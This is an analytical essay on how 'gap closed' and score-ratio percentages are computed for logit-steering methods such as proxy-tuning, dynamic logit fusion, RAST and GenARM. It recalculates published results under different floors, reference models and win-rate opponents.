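If e were 50%, EFT's 70% would become 85%. If the large base model made fewer errors than the small expert, e would be negative and the result would be below 70%. This is quite possible for factuality, since a base model could ramble, state few facts and so make few errors. Comparing EFT's 70% with proxy-tuning's 88% therefore doesn't show which method did better. Both methods use the same rule at each token, so a large difference in performance would be surprising.

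### How much of the 88% the small expert supplies

For proxy-tuning, e is known because Liu and colleagues report the 7B chat model's scores in the same table as the others. Substituting them for the steered model's scores gives the share of the gap that the small expert closes alone.

| Measure | 7B expert alone, 70B gap | Steered 70B | 7B expert alone, 13B gap | Steered 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
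| AlpacaFarm | 90.9% | 97.2% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| GSM | 31.8% | 53.1% | 63.6% | 76.7% |
| ToxiGen | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 52.3% | 65.0% | 75.2% | 81.7% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 106.6% | 121.4% | 102.9% | 105.1% |
| Mean | 76.3% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

Running the 7B chat model alone would close an average of 76.3% of the gap between the 70B base and chat models. Steering the 70B model adds 11.0 points to that average. Steering the 13B model adds only 4.6 points over the 7B chat model alone, yet it gives a higher average, 91.8%.

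The 88% is still correct as defined, and the definition is clear. Liu and colleagues also compare the steered models with the small expert, which beat them only on ToxiGen at 13B, by 0.1 points. But a high average mostly shows that a 7B chat model behaves much more like a 70B chat model than an untuned 70B model does, at least on these tests. On AlpacaFarm and ToxiGen, the small expert already does nearly everything that earns a high score.

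Arithmetic and multiple-choice TruthfulQA leave more room for the large model to contribute, and it provides part of the possible gain. On GSM, steering the 70B model gives accuracy 9.0 points above the small expert's, while tuning it directly would give a 28.8-point gain over the same expert.

The difference between the two floors is larger still in the experiments with specialized experts. The scores below are again for 70B.

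| Test | Base | Small expert | Steered | Directly tuned | Gap closed from base | Gap closed from expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodexEval | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32.0% | 8.9% |
| DS-1000 | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28.3% | −21.4% |
| TriviaQA | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 97.8% | 94.5% |
| GSM, task-tuned | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76.0% | 48.7% |

On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems in Python, steering improves the base model by 6.7 points, but the 7B expert alone scores 3.0 points higher than the steered model. At 13B the steered model scores below the expert on both programming tests, even though it closes 71.3% and 54.1% of the gaps from the base model. Someone who needs a programming assistant and sees only those two percentages might well choose the steered model, which requires running three models and writes worse code than the expert alone.

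On TriviaQA, by contrast, steering closes nearly the whole gap from either floor, and its score ratio is 99.4%. A result that holds for every choice of floor is much stronger evidence than a single high percentage. This result makes sense on a test of factual recall, where a large pretrained model has a lot to add.

### A score ratio reported as a gap closed

Fan and colleagues' method, dynamic logit fusion, uses the same correction as proxy-tuning but chooses its strength separately at every token. It aims to shift the large model's probabilities about as far from their original values, measured by KL divergence, as fine-tuning shifted the small model's. It tries strengths from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and keeps the one that brings the two shifts closest in size. When several experts are available, it adjusts the strength for each and can limit the correction to one expert per token.

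They steered Llama-2-13B with 7B and 1.1B experts. The tests were GSM8K (the arithmetic problems called GSM above), multiple-choice TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, news summarization, and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects). In the single-task experiments, each test had its own expert, usually tuned on that test's training data. In the multi-task experiments, four experts were available for every test, one for each test except MMLU, and the reference was a 13B model tuned on a mixture of the training data.

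According to the abstract, steering with 7B experts closes the performance gap to full fine-tuning by 96.4% on single tasks and 86.3% on multiple tasks. These percentages are ratios of average scores (46.09 ÷ 47.79 and 39.42 ÷ 45.68).

| Experiment | Base | Small tuned model | Steered | Directly tuned | Score ratio, as reported | Gap closed from base | Gap closed from small tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
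| Single tasks, 7B | 29.93 | 44.13 | 46.09 | 47.79 | 96.4% | 90.5% | 53.6% |
| Single tasks, 1.1B | 29.93 | 25.33 | 34.86 | 47.79 | 72.9% | 27.6% | 42.4% |
| Multiple tasks, 7B | 37.93 | 34.89 | 39.42 | 45.68 | 86.3% | 19.2% | 42.0% |
| Multiple tasks, 1.1B | 37.93 | 23.90 | 32.59 | 45.68 | 71.3% | −68.9% | 39.9% |

In the multi-task rows, the small tuned model is a single model trained on the mixed data, which is the closest small counterpart to the reference. The steered model used the four separate experts instead.

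For single tasks with 7B experts, switching to the gap closed from the base model changes the percentage little. Steering closes 90.5% of that gap, or 93.4% if one calculates the share for each task before averaging, so it recovers most of the benefit of tuning. With 1.1B experts, the reported 72.9% falls to 27.6%. The correct figure is probably about 25%, because the five printed scores average 34.39 instead of 34.86.

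In the multi-task experiments, the 13B base model already has a score ratio of 37.93 ÷ 45.68, or 83.0%. Steering with 7B experts raises this to 86.3%, while steering with 1.1B experts lowers it to 71.3%, as the average score falls from 37.93 to 32.59. Fan and colleagues describe both results as a "performance improvement of 71.3% and 86.3% over 13B multi-task tuning." But both steered models score below the multi-task tuned one, and the one with 1.1B experts is also worse than the base model. They also report that the 7B version improves on the base model by 3.93% in relative terms, which describes its effect much better.

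Even the 19.2% is an average of very different results. On GSM8K, steering with the four 7B experts raises accuracy from 6.89% to 34.87% and closes 87% of the gap. On TriviaQA, it lowers accuracy from 36.5% to 22.48%, while direct tuning raises it to 62.79%. Half of the overall average comes from MMLU, on which the directly tuned model scores 50.58%, slightly below the base model's 51.25%. MMLU therefore has no gap for steering to close, but it still adds about 25 points to each of the three models' overall averages, which pushes the ratios between those averages toward 100%.

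Guessing also inflates score ratios on multiple-choice tests, because it earns points. The untuned 1.1B model scores 25.02% on MMLU, about what guessing among four options would earn, yet its score ratio against the multi-task tuned 13B model is 49%.

The score ratio can understate a new method's advantage over an older one. Fan and colleagues also ran ordinary proxy-tuning with the 7B experts and got an average of 44.43 on the single tasks. That is a score ratio of 93.0%, only 3.4 percentage points below the dynamic version's. Ordinary proxy-tuning closes 81.2% of the gap between the base model and the directly fine-tuned large model, and the dynamic version closes 90.5%. Measured from the small expert instead, the figures are 8.2% and 53.6%. In that experiment ordinary proxy-tuning added just 0.30 points to the 7B experts' own average and the dynamic version added 1.96, so most of the gain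 over using the small expert alone came from the new method.

The 1.1B rows also show that the small expert isn't always the stricter floor. These experts score lower than the 13B base model, so measuring from them counts some of what the base model could already do as a gain from steering. In the last row of the table, steering makes the base model worse but still "closes" 39.9% of the gap measured from the small expert. A steered model is only worth using if it beats both the base model and the small expert, so the higher of the two is the safer floor.

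A score ratio can still be useful to someone choosing between two finished systems, one steered and one directly tuned, who may want to know what fraction of the score they would give up. It doesn't measure how much steering contributed, so "closing the gap" is the wrong name for it.

### The base model with a better prompt

The base model's score also depends on whether the prompt includes worked examples. Liu and colleagues left them out of every prompt because the chat models handled them badly, but base models rely on examples to show them what kind of text should come next. The 70B base model solved 9.6% of the GSM problems without any examples. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that introduced these models, reports 56.8% for the same model on the same test with eight examples in the prompt.

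In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) provide the missing comparison for the chat models. They tested Meta's chat models alongside Tülu 2, their own tuned versions of Llama-2, with eight worked examples in the prompt. Like Liu and colleagues, they took the last number in a response as the answer.

| Model | GSM, no examples | GSM, eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 12.0% |
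| 13B chat | 32.4% | 9.0% |
| 70B chat | 51.8% | 59.0% |
| 70B base | 9.6% | 56.8% |

The examples cut the 7B chat model's accuracy by about half and the 13B model's by more than two thirds. This supports the decision to leave them out, especially since the 7B chat model is the expert in every steered model. But the 70B chat model scored higher with examples than without, so this reason doesn't apply to the 70B reference.

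Given eight examples each, the 70B base and chat models score only 2.2 points apart. Every GSM score that Ivison and colleagues report is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests that they tested 200 questions. The standard error of the chat model's score would then be about 3.5 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. The scores also come from different evaluation programs, whose prompts may differ. Neither sampling error nor the different programs could plausibly explain the 47-point gap between the base model's two scores.

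Most of the 42.2-point gap on GSM therefore seems to come from the base model failing to treat the prompt as a problem to solve, since the 70B base model could already do the arithmetic. By the formula that gives steering 53.1%, prompting the base model with eight examples would close 112% of the gap to the chat model without examples. If the prompted base model became the floor, the denominator would be negative again, and the formula would give the steered model 496% even though it scores 24.8 points below the floor.

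The expert tuned specifically for GSM gives a more sensible test, because direct tuning there reaches 67.9%, well above the prompted base model. The steered model scores 53.9%, which closes 76.0% of the gap if the floor is the unprompted base model, but −26% if the floor is the prompted one. The negative figure arises because the steered model scores 2.9 points below the prompted base model. That difference is only about one and a half standard errors, so it's fair to say that steering and prompting did about equally well.

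Someone who already has Llama-2-70B and wants it to solve word problems can supply eight examples much more easily than two additional models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully written prompt can be surprisingly competitive with instruction tuning. They object that such prompts tend to be long, which slows every response and leaves less room for other text in a limited context window. The objection is fair, though steering also slows every response. A stronger argument for using the unprompted model as the floor is that worked arithmetic examples help only with arithmetic, whereas a chat expert changes the model's behavior across many kinds of requests.

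The right choice between the two floors depends on what the user would do without steering. The unprompted base model suits a service whose users type a question and expect an answer. For a fixed task, someone can write the prompt once and reuse it, so the prompted base model is the right floor, and a paper that leaves it out probably overstates what steering contributes.

Fan and colleagues found that steering with 7B experts beat giving the 13B base model five examples, both on the four individual tasks and on MMLU. Giving the steered model the examples as well improved its MMLU score much further but made little difference on the individual tasks. Most of their experts had been trained on the same kind of problem as the test, unlike the general chat expert used for the 88% result.

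## Which tuned large model should serve as the reference

The tuned model at the top of the scale needs to be chosen as carefully as the floor, because one large base model can have several directly tuned versions. In Liu and colleagues' results, a model steered by an expert tuned on GSM problems closes 76.0% of the gap to a 70B model that they tuned on the same problems, but 105% of the gap to Llama-2-70B-Chat, their reference for general instructions.

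The 76.0% is relative to a matched reference, the large model tuned with the same data and method as the small expert. A shortfall from it measures what is lost by tuning a small model and transferring the result to the large one through steering. Another option is the strongest reference, the best tuned version of the large model that someone could obtain, whatever the recipe. A shortfall from this reference measures what a user gives up by steering the large model instead of tuning it directly. Llama-2-70B-Chat is neither kind of reference for the GSM expert, so the 105% is hard to interpret.

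### The case for a matched reference

If the small pair were as large as the model it steers and came from the same training run as the reference, proxy-tuning would reproduce the reference and close 100% of the gap. With a matched reference, any shortfall from 100% therefore comes from the difference in size, apart from chance differences between training runs. If the reference was instead tuned on more or better data, the steered model would probably fall short of it even if everything the small model learned carried over perfectly.

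*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) comes close to this limiting case. In its experiments, a base model generates the solution, but a token from a same-sized model trained by reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the base model's token wherever the two disagree. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this recovered 106.6% of the RL gain for Qwen3-4B, 88.6% for Qwen3-8B and 86.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME24), Qwen3-4B recovered the whole gain with only 4.5% of its tokens coming from the RL model. These figures differ from 100% by up to 13.5 points even though the models are the same size, so a recovery of about 90% between models of different sizes isn't clear evidence that much of the gain was lost in the transfer.

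The matched reference is also the alternative a team gives up when it chooses to steer. With the same dataset and training method, the team could either tune a 7B model and use it to steer the 70B model, or tune the 70B model directly.

There are three objections to tuning the large model with the small expert's recipe. The settings may suit the small model better, leaving the reference weaker than it could be. Researchers may also have developed the recipe on small models, which would favor the expert. Finally, if the recipe hardly improves the large model, steering has little to recover, and recovering a high percentage of that small gain doesn't show that steering could transfer something harder to learn.

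For a single test and a fixed floor, the choice of reference affects how close two steered models seem to be to direct tuning, but not which of them ranks higher, because both improvements are divided by the same number.

### RAST, with a nearly matched reference

Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use the proxy-tuning rule in *RAST* to transfer mathematical reasoning. They propose that RL mostly teaches a model when to check a step, go back or try another approach, and that these habits depend little on model size. In one test, they fed 50 solutions by an RL-trained 32B model to its base model token by token. The base model's most probable next token matched the solution 95.2% of the time.

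They took their tuned models from Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), who trained ten base models with one simple recipe in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. In this kind of training, a model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens of correct solutions more probable and those of wrong solutions less probable. Before this training, the models had only been pretrained, with no fine-tuning on worked solutions.

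Ouyang and colleagues steered the Qwen2.5-32B base model with the 14B pair. The reference was the 32B model from the same collection. The table also gives the share of the gap that the 14B expert would close alone, calculated from its scores in the same paper.

| Test | Problems | 32B base | 14B expert | Steered 32B | Tuned 32B | Gap closed by expert alone | Gap closed by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
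| MATH500 | 500 | 68.6 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 75.6% | 95.3% |
| AIME24 | 30 | 3.3 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 | 45.7% | 61.7% |
| AMC23 | 40 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 36.3% | 74.3% |
| Minerva | 272 | 21.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 88.9% | 104.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 33.1 | 42.9 | 43.5 | 44.9 | 83.1% | 88.1% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 93.1 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 57.7% | 84.6% |
| Mean | | | | | | 64.5% | 84.8% |

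As with the Llama-2 chat models, most of the average comes from the expert, which scores 64.5% on its own. Steering adds 20.3 points. On OlympiadBench, running the 32B model with two 14B models solves only 0.6 percentage points more problems than running the 14B expert alone.

Steering with a smaller expert closes less of the gap but gives better evidence of transfer. The 7B expert alone closes 29.7% of the gap on average, and steering with it closes 63.4%. On GSM8K, the expert scores 91.9% and the 32B base model 93.1%, but the steered model scores 94.4%. Neither model scores that high alone, so steering must be helping the large model use abilities it already has.

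The results with the 1.5B pair are harder to interpret because the 1.5B expert and the 32B reference learned to respond to different prompts. Zeng and colleagues trained their smallest Qwen models with a plain prompt that only asks for step-by-step thinking, and the larger ones with a chat-style prompt that also asks for the final answer in a box. No single prompt suits both models, and Ouyang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to this mismatch. Steering with the 1.5B pair closes about 27% of the gap on average. That average includes a corrected figure for Minerva, because the paper prints 84.1% but the scores it reports (21.0, 25.1 and 33.6) give 32.5%.

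The percentages are also less precise than they look. The 84.6% on GSM8K is 2.2 points out of a gap of 2.6. Treating the three scores as independent and each problem as right or wrong gives that percentage a standard error of about 29 percentage points. Averaging over 32 runs and using the same problems for every model should make the true error smaller, but nobody could tell 84.6% from 100% on this test. The 104.8% on Minerva comes from a lead of 0.6 points on 272 problems and doesn't show that steering beats direct tuning.

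### How well matched the reference is

All the Qwen models from 1.5B to 32B were trained on the same roughly 8,000 harder problems from the MATH dataset. They were also trained with the same algorithm, GRPO, which rewards a solution for being better than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

One setting that does differ is the penalty for moving away from the base model. It is ten times as large for models above 14B parameters as for the rest, so the 32B reference was trained with a larger penalty than the expert. This holds the reference closer to its starting point and may have lowered its score. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, found with a 7B model that removing such penalties gave the best final performance. Their training differs in other ways, so it isn't certain that the penalty hurt the 32B reference, but if it did, the comparison is biased in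 RAST's favor.

A reference tuned with the same recipe can even score lower than the smaller tuned model. In Ouyang and colleagues' evaluation, the tuned 14B model scores 14.4% on AIME24 and the tuned 7B model 15.6%. When they steered the 14B base model with the 7B pair, it scored 16.2%, which by the formula closes 123.4% of the gap between the base and tuned 14B models. But the tuned 7B model alone would close 116% of it. The reversal could be chance, since AIME24 has only 30 problems, or the recipe may have worked less well at 14B.

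Decoding also differed. Ouyang and colleagues had the base models always output the most probable token (greedy decoding), while the steered and tuned models sampled. The base score on AIME24 can vary considerably. Zeng and colleagues' 32B base model solved 10.0% of the problems in one greedy run and averaged 4.5% over 32 sampled runs, while Ouyang and colleagues' greedy run gave 3.3%. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the greedy runs solved three and one, respectively. Steering closes 61.7% of the gap if the base score is 3.3%, 59.7% if it is 4.5% and 47.2% if it is 10.0%.

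On the larger tests, greedy decoding probably makes RAST's results look slightly worse than they are. Sampling lets improbable tokens into a long derivation, which hurts an untuned model more. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, sharpening alone, which makes a base model's likelier choices likelier still, recovered between 17.7% and 26.7% of the RL gain over standard sampling on MATH500. Greedy decoding is an extreme case of favoring likely tokens, so a sampled floor would probably be lower and the recovery higher. RAST's 95.3% recovery on MATH500 would change little, because the floor hardly matters when the steered score is so close to the reference.

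Ouyang and colleagues were right to evaluate the reference again instead of copying its published scores. Zeng and colleagues report 42.6% on Minerva for the tuned 32B model, but it scores 33.6% in the newer evaluation. The 14B model's score is also lower in the newer evaluation, by about eight points, and the base model's by about seven. The models are the same, so the evaluation has evidently changed. Combining the new steered score with the old reference score would have changed the 104.8% to 61%.

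A matched reference lets researchers compare behavior as well as scores. When Ouyang and colleagues repeated their token-by-token check with the steered model, agreement with the tuned 32B model's solutions rose from 95.2% to 96.4%. That removes only about a quarter of the disagreements, even though steering closes nearly the whole accuracy gap on the same problems. The steered model often reaches the right answer through steps that the reference would not take.

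This may be an advantage when a user can sample many answers and check them. Ouyang and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if any of up to 32 attempts was correct. On that measure, the steered model matched or beat the tuned model on all six tests. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* similarly reports that same-size borrowing with Qwen3-8B did better over 256 attempts than either the base or the RL model. A tuned model can therefore be harder to match on average accuracy than on the best of many attempts.

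### Stronger models from the same 32B base

Several groups have trained much better reasoning models from Qwen2.5-32B. Hu and colleagues used about 129,000 problems, sixteen times as many as Zeng and colleagues, and finished with 100 training steps on about 13,000 problems that the model rarely solved. Their 32B model scores 48.1% on AIME24. *DAPO* (2025) reaches 50% with 17,000 problems whose answers are all whole numbers. It drops the penalty for diverging from the base model, lets the probability of unlikely tokens increase faster, and skips problems on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

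Later runs score higher. *FIPO* (2026) uses DAPO's data but gives more weight to tokens that shape the rest of the solution, and its score peaks at 58% before settling at about 56%. The peak would be the wrong reference, because choosing a checkpoint by its test score inflates that score. *VAPO* (2025) reports 60.4%.

These numbers come from different evaluations, so the settings need checking before RAST's steered score can be compared with them. Ouyang and colleagues averaged 32 runs with a limit of 16,384 tokens, sampling each token from the most probable ones that together make up 95% of the probability. *DAPO* also averages 32 runs, but it allows up to 20,480 tokens and samples from the top 70% of the probability, which excludes more of the unlikely tokens and may raise its score slightly. Hu and colleagues averaged 16 runs. *VAPO* reports that its comparison with *DAPO* used identical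 settings.

The differences in evaluation can't explain most of the gap. *DAPO* reports that a run with plain GRPO, the algorithm used to train the SimpleRL-Zoo models, reached 30%, close to the 27% of Zeng and colleagues' model. Changes in training then raised the score from 30% to 50% under the same evaluation. A longer limit would also do little for the steered model, because its AIME24 solutions average only 1,165 tokens.

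| Reference trained from Qwen2.5-32B | AIME24 | Gap closed by 14B expert alone | Gap closed by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues (matched) | 27.6 | 45.7% | 61.7% |
| Plain GRPO run in *DAPO* | 30 | 41.6% | 56.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | 48.1 | 24.8% | 33.5% |
| *DAPO* | 50 | 23.8% | 32.1% |
| *FIPO* | 56 | 21.1% | 28.5% |
| *VAPO* | 60.4 | 19.4% | 26.3% |

The steered model is the same in every row, but the share it recovers falls from 61.7% to about a third with the first much stronger references and to about a quarter with the strongest. The same pattern appears on MATH500, which has more problems. Hu and colleagues' 32B model scores 92.2% there, and using it as the reference lowers the recovery from 95.3% to 51.3%.

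If M is the matched reference's score and S the strongest reference's score, the two percentages are related by

gap closed to S = gap closed to M × (M − B) ÷ (S − B).

For AIME24 and Hu and colleagues' model, this is 61.7% × 24.3 ÷ 44.8, or 33.5%. The second factor, 24.3 ÷ 44.8, depends only on how good the recipe is, not on the steered score. The steered model scores 29.8 points below the stronger model: 9.3 points between the steered model and the matched reference, and 20.5 between the matched reference and the stronger model. So about two thirds of the shortfall comes from the recipe and one third from the transfer.

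That split assumes that a better recipe would transfer as well as the simple one did, which may be optimistic. On AIME24, Hu and colleagues' 7B model scores 17.9% and their 32B model 48.1%, a difference of 30 points. The corresponding difference for the SimpleRL-Zoo models in Ouyang and colleagues' evaluation is 12 points. More intensive training seems to give the large model abilities that the 7B model doesn't acquire, and a 7B expert can't transfer abilities it lacks. Steering the 32B base model with Hu and colleagues' 7B pair and comparing the result with their own 32B model would show whether a high matched recovery survives a better recipe. Even that comparison wouldn't be perfectly matched, since only the 32B model got the final training on hard problems.

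Hu and colleagues' 7B model scores 17.9% on AIME24 and 81.4% on MATH500, almost the same as RAST's steered 32B model, which scores 18.3% and 80.7%. On these two tests, someone who can download the 7B model has little reason to run a 32B model and two 14B models together. A comparison with matched models alone would not show this, because every model in it has the same limited training.

### The case for the strongest reference, and its limits

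People who choose between systems usually care about the result and not about why one is better, so the strongest reference is the relevant one for them. As the table above shows, 61.7% is the share of what one simple recipe achieved, not of what RL can achieve for a 32B model.

The main objection is that this percentage depends on the quality of the two training recipes as well as the quality of the steering. A low value might mean that the correction transferred badly, or that the reference had sixteen times as much training data. A fair comparison of the two routes would use the best available version of each, with an expert from the strongest small-model recipe and a well-chosen steering strength. Ouyang and colleagues multiplied the correction by 1.0 in their main experiments, although 0.5 gave the highest accuracy in their tests on MATH500. Choosing the strength on the test problems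 would unfairly favor steering, so a separate set of problems is needed.

The strongest reference also changes over time. RAST's AIME24 score corresponds to 32.1% against *DAPO* in March 2025, but 26.3% against *VAPO* a month later, though the steered model is the same. Such comparisons can still be made, but the percentage should be reported with a named reference and a date.

Researchers can also disagree about which models count. *VAPO* trains a second network, called a value model, to predict during training whether a partly written solution will succeed. *FIPO* objects that the value models in this line of work come from models already fine-tuned on long worked solutions, and so bring in outside knowledge. *VAPO* states that none of its experiments introduce fine-tuning data, though its description of how the value model learns mentions a fine-tuned model as one possible source of practice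 solutions. The dispute matters a lot for a matched reference, which requires the same training, but much less for the strongest reference, since users can benefit from knowledge wherever it came from.

These references differ in solution length as well as accuracy. The matched 32B model's solutions to AIME24 problems average 1,184 tokens, about the same as the steered model's. *FIPO* lengthened its model's reasoning from about 4,000 tokens to more than 10,000. A user with a fixed budget per answer might not be able to use the strongest model, even if someone else has already trained it. The best reference for that user is the most accurate model within the budget.

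I think a paper about a steering method should report the matched percentage first, because only that percentage measures the method. It should then give the score of the best directly tuned version of the same base model, so that readers can see how much a better tuning recipe could improve the result. If that version is public, getting its score requires no extra training.

### GenARM and the choice of opponent

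The upper end of the scale depends on which model is the reference. When the score is a win rate, it also depends on the opponent, the model whose answers a judge compares with the tested model's.

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, steer large models with a small reward model instead of an expert and an anti-expert. The reward model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. It has the form of a language model, so it gives a log-probability to every possible next token, and this serves as the reward for that token. The steered probability is then

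steered ∝ large base × (reward model)^(1/β),

where a smaller β makes the steering stronger. Nothing needs subtracting, because training fits these log-probabilities themselves to the preferences: added up over a whole answer, they should come out higher for the better answer of each pair.

The large model in Xu and colleagues' experiments was Tulu2-70B, which had already been trained on examples of good answers. The reference was Tulu2-DPO-70B, the same model after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Ivison and colleagues had trained both models. Xu and colleagues trained their 7B reward model from Tulu2-7B, using the same preference data and Ivison and colleagues' main training settings. The reference's training therefore closely matches the reward model's, although the two training objectives are not identical.

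That difference appears when the models are the same size. With a 7B base model, GenARM does better than the 7B DPO model when each is compared with Tulu2-7B. A pair of equal size need not reproduce the reference, as it must in proxy-tuning. A shortfall at 70B therefore combines the transfer loss with a possible advantage of the training method, which could hide part of that loss.

Steering the 70B model recovers more than 70% of the gap to the DPO model when its answers are compared with Tulu2-7B's. When the same answers are compared with GPT-4's, steering recovers only 50%, or a little over 60% after adjusting for the judge's preference for long answers. Both comparisons use the same large base model, steered model and reference.

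A simple model of win rates explains why this can happen. Each system has a strength, and its log-odds of beating an opponent equal its strength minus the opponent's. The strengths below are invented.

| System | Strength | Win rate against a weak opponent (strength 0) | Win rate against a strong opponent (strength 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base | 1.0 | 73.1% | 4.7% |
| Steered | 2.0 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
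| Directly tuned | 2.6 | 93.1% | 19.8% |
| Gap closed | 62.5% | 75% | 48% |

The percentage of the gap closed changes with the opponent, even though no system has become better or worse. The steered and tuned models both beat the weak opponent most of the time, which brings their win rates closer together. Win rates against the strong opponent are low, which brings those of the base and steered models closer together instead. An opponent about as strong as the systems under test avoids most of this distortion. It is also useful to compare the steered and tuned models directly. When Xu and colleagues did this at 70B, the DPO model was slightly ahead.

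Both 70B models had to be compressed by storing their weights at lower precision. The compression affects the floor, the steered model and the reference, so its effects may largely cancel out when they are compared, but a full-precision DPO model might be a stronger reference.

The best alternative to steering also need not be a tuned model. Xu and colleagues had the 70B model, without preference tuning, write 16 answers to each prompt and used an ordinary 7B reward model to choose one. This method scored higher against GPT-4 than even the 70B DPO model did, after adjustment for length. However, its answers were much shorter than GPT-4's, which the adjustment rewards, and it lost to GenARM when the judge compared the two directly. It also requires about 16 times as much generation by the large model. Still, a search for the strongest competitor to steering should include methods like this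 one.

### Released chat models, and experts that learned from them

A released chat model is the most convenient reference because researchers don't have to train it and anyone can repeat the comparison. A company may also have spent more on it than a research group could. Users can download it, so it is a realistic alternative to steering.

A released model may not be the strongest one for a given task. On GSM, the 70B model that Liu and colleagues tuned themselves beats the 70B chat model by 16 points. If it replaces the chat model as the reference for the general 7B chat expert, the share of the gap closed falls from 53.1% to 38.4%. A released model may also have been tuned differently from the small expert. Even two chat models with the same family name may have had different data or numbers of training rounds, and the developer may not publish enough detail to check.

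The comparison is further complicated if the developer used the large chat model to train the small one. Meta appears to have fine-tuned the smaller Llama-2-Chat models partly on answers that the 70B chat model generated and a reward model selected. If so, the 7B expert behind the 88% had already learned from the reference. The difference between that expert and the 7B base model would then contain some of what Meta's training taught the 70B chat model, and steering would pass part of it on to the 70B base model.

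This would weaken the usual interpretation of the 88%. Proxy-tuning is supposed to make tuning the large model unnecessary, but this expert would depend on Meta having tuned the large model first. A team that tuned a 7B model on the same human-written data, without any answers from the 70B model, might get a weaker expert and a lower percentage. The effect could also be small. A 7B model can imitate the style of better answers without becoming able to produce them, and most of the 88% comes from tests on which style and caution strongly affect the score.

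Newer families may have the same problem, depending on when in training the small models learned from larger ones. Alibaba appears to have used large Qwen3 models as teachers when it fine-tuned the smaller ones. The expert would then have knowledge from the teachers that the anti-expert lacks, so the subtraction would leave that knowledge in the correction. Meta appears to have used the outputs of larger Llama 3.1 models when it pretrained the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models. Both the expert and the anti-expert would then have the larger models' knowledge, so much of it should cancel.

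Two sets of results avoid the problem. The SimpleRL-Zoo models learned from their own attempts and a program that checked the answers, so the 14B expert in RAST received nothing from the 32B reference. Liu and colleagues' trivia and GSM experts learned from the same datasets as the large references, and steering closed most of the gap on both tasks. High recoveries are therefore possible without help from the reference. Measuring how much such help contributed to the 88% would require tuning a 7B Llama-2 model on Meta's other data without the 70B model's answers, but Meta has not released that data.

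## What happens when the reference is poorly tuned

Two models that start from the same weights and train on the same data can still score very differently. Much of the difference can come from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A model learns too little if the rate is too low and can lose abilities it already had if the rate is too high. A reference trained on the right data with the right method can therefore still be weak, which makes steering look better than it is.

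Suppose better settings would raise the reference's score from D to D′ while B and P stay the same. Steering still adds P − B points, but the gap is now D′ − B, so the share becomes

R′ = R × (D − B) ÷ (D′ − B).

If better tuning would have raised the reference's score by Δ points, the corrected share of the gap closed is R × gap ÷ (gap + Δ), where R is the reported share and gap is the reference's measured lead over the base model. When Δ equals the gap, the corrected share is half the reported one. As long as the steered model beats the base model, a poorly tuned reference can only inflate the reported share.

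A missed improvement of the same size matters more when the gap is narrow. The next table shows the formula's results for the two tasks for which Liu and colleagues tuned Llama-2-70B themselves.

| Points missed by the reference | TriviaQA (gap of 17.9 points) | GSM (gap of 58.3 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.8% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 87.9% | 73.5% |
| 5 | 76.4% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 62.7% | 64.9% |

On TriviaQA, a reference that is only two points too low adds about ten percentage points to the share.

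### A better reference in proxy-tuning's own appendix

Liu and colleagues trained on 87,622 TriviaQA questions and 7,473 GSM problems. They used the settings from Ivison and colleagues' Tülu 2 models: two passes through the data, 128 examples per step and a learning rate of 0.00002. That is about 1,370 training steps on TriviaQA and 117 on GSM. They don't describe searching for better settings. At 70B, a search would have required repeating a run that used 256 TPU chips.

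In an appendix, they also report tuning the 13B and 70B models with LoRA on the same data. The LoRA settings, a rank of 64 and a learning rate of 0.0001, also came from Tülu 2.

| | TriviaQA, 13B | GSM, 13B | TriviaQA, 70B | GSM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 36.8 | 6.6 | 45.2 | 9.6 |
| Steered | 55.9 | 43.9 | 62.7 | 53.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 59.5 | 51.0 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| LoRA | 66.0 | 32.4 | 75.3 | 63.0 |
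| Gap closed, full fine-tuning as reference | 84.1% | 84.0% | 97.8% | 76.0% |
| Gap closed, LoRA as reference | 65.4% | 144.6% | 58.1% | 83.0% |

On TriviaQA at 70B, the steered model is 0.4 points behind the fully tuned model but 12.6 points behind the LoRA model. With 11,313 test questions, the standard error of either difference is about 0.6 points, so steering roughly matches full fine-tuning but does clearly worse than LoRA.

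The reported average for the two tasks at 70B is 86.9%. Using the better reference for each task, LoRA for TriviaQA and full fine-tuning for GSM, lowers it to 67.1%. At 13B, the average falls from 84% to 74.7%. Liu and colleagues observe that the benefit of task adaptation doesn't shrink as the base model grows, and their averages rise slightly from 13B to 70B, but with the better references the averages fall by almost eight points.

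Using LoRA for both tasks wouldn't solve the problem. At 13B the average would be 105%, because the 13B LoRA model scores only 32.4% on GSM, below the fully tuned 7B expert's 40.6%. Neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning is reliably the stronger reference at these settings.

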